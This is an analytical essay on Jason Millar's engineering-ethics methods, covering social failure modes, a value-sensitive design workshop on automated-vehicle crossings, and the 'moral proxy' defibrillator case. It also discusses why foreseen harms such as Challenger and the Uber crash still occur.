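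The setting also affected how serious a failure seemed. Two of the scenarios involved the same failure mode, a lapse of common sense. In one, the chatbot said that no African country's name begins with K, and people worried about misinformation at a trivia night. In the other, it suggested a recipe containing nuts for a guest with an allergy, and people worried about injury. Analysts should therefore score severity again when a product moves to a new setting. For example, a recorder that has passed its analysis in a sports injury clinic needs a new analysis before it goes into a psychiatric ward.

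## How the idea relates to the Ottawa lab's design practice

The social FMEA came from McGill, and Millar's own work on design methods takes a different approach. He directs the Canadian Robotics and AI Ethical Design Lab (CRAiEDL), which draws on several disciplines and gets its money from the Canada Foundation for Innovation. The University of Ottawa says the lab's purpose is to develop concepts, frameworks and tools for designing and using robotics and AI responsibly. These are intended for students, start-ups, private companies and policymakers.

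The lab developed around Millar's Canada Research Chair, a federally funded research post. When the University of Ottawa announced the chair's renewal, it listed three aims: to investigate ethical issues in robotics and AI, to develop practical design methods for engineers, and to develop policy and policy tools for governing the technology. A taxonomy of social failure modes would fit best under design methods.

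### The 2020 framework

*A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020) sets out one such method. In 2016 the American road safety regulator asked makers of automated vehicles to explain how they dealt with "ethical considerations", meaning conflicts among values. Some manufacturers and engineering bodies replied that they had no clear way of doing this, and the regulator dropped the request a year later.

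The framework builds on Value Sensitive Design, an approach that has designers ask whom a technology affects, what those people value and where their values conflict. It lets designers decide how to do this. Millar and his co-authors thought engineers, who want quick methods that give consistent results, would reasonably reject anything so open-ended. They therefore turned the approach into a fixed series of short tasks that require little knowledge of ethics, though the tasks do not include a formula for the right answer.

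After seven trial workshops, five of them at a large technology firm, the researchers ran a four-hour study at Stanford University. The 16 participants came from companies affiliated with Stanford's automotive research centre. Most were engineers, and the rest included managers and computer scientists. The researchers put them in groups of three or four and separated colleagues so that nobody would fall into their usual role.

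Each group had to decide what an automated car should do as it approaches a pedestrian crossing. The car is 100 feet away, the speed limit is 25 miles per hour, and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20 percent chance of stepping out. At the limit, the car would arrive in under three seconds, although it could still stop in time on a dry road. The difficulty is how much to slow down for someone who will probably stay put. The groups had California's law on crossings and graphs of stopping distances and injuries. They spent 15 minutes on the problem before hearing about the framework, and then worked through five steps:

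1. List everyone the design affects, directly or indirectly. The researchers encouraged each group to find at least 20 such stakeholders and then to borrow from the other groups' lists.
2. Choose three to five of them and write down their goals, such as getting home, and their values, such as mobility.
3. Describe up to four conflicts by completing the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …". The pedestrian and the passenger both value mobility, for example, but one has to wait for the other.
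4. Try to resolve one conflict. A group can dissolve it by satisfying both values, as a footbridge would, find a compromise that partly satisfies both, or make a trade-off that gives up one for the other.
5. Sketch a solution and present it. This can be a technical design, but also a design principle or a plan for consulting people.

A team could use the same steps on the clinic's recorder. The doctor wants a summary without typing it, while the patient wants to mention her drinking without being recorded. A pause button would be a compromise, and doing without the recorder would be a trade-off. The framework is better than FMEA at producing options like these, but FMEA is better at finding what could go wrong with them. The team could then put the pause button through an FMEA, which might reveal that patients are too embarrassed to ask for it.

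### What the workshop showed

Millar and colleagues report that some groups had considered values, or named the pedestrian and the passenger, in the opening exercise, but that the lists of stakeholders became much longer once the groups used the framework. They do not describe the groups' final designs. In the closing discussion, participants called the framework useful and said they could imagine using parts of it at work. They also found values hard to name and wanted more examples of compromises and trade-offs. Several wanted a rule for choosing which stakeholders to keep, but the researchers had deliberately left this open so that groups would not simply pick the obvious ones.

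The workshop shows that engineers can complete the steps in a few hours and that these engineers thought it worth doing. The longer lists are weak evidence of anything more, since the instructions asked for at least 20 names and had the groups share them. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time discussing the problem without the framework, and no independent judge rated the designs. The participants also gave their opinions to the people who had created the workshop. The study did not check whether participants later used any of it at work.

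The more serious limitation for finding social failures is that the engineers had to guess what the other stakeholders wanted. One participant remarked that these people "might surprise you" if someone asked them. For instance, pedestrians often look for a nod or a wave from the driver before they step into a crossing. Engineers could easily list "safety" and "mobility" as a pedestrian's values without thinking of this signal, and then design a car that stops correctly but leaves the pedestrian unsure whether it has detected her.

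### A device that answers for its user

The car would act on the groups' choice long after they had made it. Millar had already considered what it means for a device to do this. *Technology as Moral Proxy* (Millar, 2015) uses the example of Jane, a fictional heart patient whose story draws on real patients' accounts. Her implanted defibrillator monitors her heartbeat and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. After three uneventful years, it goes off during a meeting at work, giving her seven series of shocks that feel like kicks from a horse. Her doctors tell her that the device "performed perfectly" and saved her life.

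When a patient cannot speak for herself, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted. Jane's defibrillator takes over this role. It resuscitates her while it is active, and a doctor can deactivate it to respect a wish not to be resuscitated. Either setting amounts to a moral decision made on Jane's behalf, so Millar argues that the setting should match her wishes and that changing it should not be a burden, because otherwise designers or doctors are making a decision that belongs to her.

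Suppose Jane decided that she never wanted another shock but could not get anyone to change the setting. The next time her heart faltered, the device would shock her against her wishes even if every component worked. This could count as a social failure under the definition in Millar's 2020 chapter. The social defect would be the assumption that a patient who once wanted resuscitation always will.

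Millar extends the argument to self-driving cars. He thinks owners should make some decisions where designers can foresee that the car may have to risk either the owner's life or someone else's. This is less convincing than the defibrillator case, because a pedestrian has no say in the owner's settings. The 2020 framework handles this better because engineers using it consider pedestrians from the start.

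### What the documents connect

The documents do not support describing the concept of social failure modes as the lab's method, or the framework as a way of finding such failure modes. The framework paper does not use the term "social failure", cite the handbook chapter or mention CRAiEDL. The university's descriptions of the lab and the chair do not mention social failure modes either.

The clearest published link is C4E Journal's reading list for the chapter, which includes the framework and the article on moral proxies. It also includes two works on Value Sensitive Design, so the chapter and the framework probably share some intellectual background. But appearing on the list doesn't mean that one work developed from the other. The list also includes the social FMEA, which does build on the chapter.

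The chapter and the framework also share an aim. Robohub's profile of Jason Millar, from when he taught at Carleton University, describes his research as developing design methods that help to anticipate technology's social implications. His current University of Ottawa profile mentions helping engineers bring ethical thinking into their daily work. The chapter and the framework both fit these descriptions, but so would many methods that have nothing to do with social failure.

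Millar does not always use "failure" in the chapter's sense. In 2023, Millar and Hepner criticised a standard definition of safety-critical systems for counting only harm from failures and leaving out harm to people who use a technology as intended. Under the chapter's definition, some of the omitted harm would also count as failure. Readers searching his later work for examples of social failure should therefore also look under "intended use". An analyst who combines the framework with the concept should present the combination as their own.

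### When people already know

The chapter and the framework are most useful if foreseeing more harm would lead engineers to prevent more of it. Kroll and his three co-authors give many examples of harm that occurred despite foresight. The risk department of Silicon Valley Bank, for example, ran a stress test that showed rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. It responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, suffered a run on its deposits, and collapsed.

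The death of Elaine Herzberg is closer to the crossing exercise. An Uber test car struck her as she crossed a road in Arizona in 2018. As Millar and Hepner recount, Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while it tested its own driving software. The company said this reduced the potential for erratic behaviour. The danger of switching off emergency brakes was clear without a workshop, and leaving them on could have helped. However, American accident investigators also found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. An analysis of social failures might have caught this wrong assumption about how people behave.

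It is hard to know how often each problem occurs, because Kroll and his co-authors chose well-known disasters, and investigators of disasters look for ignored warnings. Warnings that a company heeded rarely lead to an inquiry. The examples Kroll and his co-authors chose also include a real lack of foresight. The developers of a healthcare algorithm were worried about bias, but used the cost of past care to measure how ill patients were. Black patients in the United States had less spent on them for the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

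Future engineers also expect organisational obstacles. Oostveen and Eimontaite (2026), in *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, surveyed 98 master's students in robotics and applied AI at Cranfield University in England. Sixty percent said they would definitely speak out about an ethical problem in a technology they were developing. Although 79 percent believed they would follow their profession's code of ethics, only 48 percent thought it realistic to expect practising engineers to do so at all times. In their written answers, students mentioned the pursuit of profit, pressure from superiors and the difficulty of following principles in a hierarchy. These are mostly predictions, although some of the students already worked in industry. If the students are right, teaching engineers to notice more problems will achieve little when somebody else decides what to release.

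A defender of Millar could reply that engineers' reports are harder to ignore if they describe a failure. A manager can acknowledge an ethical concern without acting on it, but a failure mode in an engineering record has a severity score and usually a person responsible for it. Somebody has to fix it or accept the risk, and an investigator can later find out who did.

A little indirect evidence supports this. C4E Journal summarises a 2020 field experiment by Cowgill and colleagues with 400 machine learning engineers, in which reminding them that bias was possible was almost as effective as de-biasing the algorithms. This suggests that naming a problem can help when the people who hear about it are able to fix it, but it doesn't show how a manager with a launch date would respond.

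The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is strong evidence against relying on a record of failure modes alone. NASA used FMEA, and from 1982 it recorded in its list of critical items that a failed seal in a booster joint could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. In 1985 NASA made the seals a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for flight after flight, including Challenger's last in January 1986. Engineers had also warned about launching in the cold, as Kroll and his co-authors describe, but pressure at NASA and its contractor outweighed the engineers' warnings.

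Kroll and his co-authors think such records are necessary for investigating failures, but say researchers still need to test whether AI documentation actually reduces risk. They consider it more important that an organisation has agreed in advance to act on a warning. They give the example of the "error budget" that large technology companies use to keep online services running. Managers decide beforehand how much failure they will tolerate, and engineers can delay new features once a service exceeds that limit. Executives can usually overrule the engineers, but the process makes this deliberately difficult.

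A company could make a similar commitment about social failures, for instance by delaying any release with an unresolved failure mode of severity 9 or 10 unless a named executive signs for it. But it might not keep this commitment, because a product that harms bystanders may still sell well, whereas outages cost the company money. In such cases, Kroll and his co-authors think the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

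In their policy work, Millar and Hepner propose three rules for testing dangerous AI and robots in public, modelled on medical research: better informed consent, fuller reporting of harmful incidents and keeping existing safeguards in place. The third rule would have required Uber to leave the Volvo's emergency braking on, regardless of what its engineers had foreseen.
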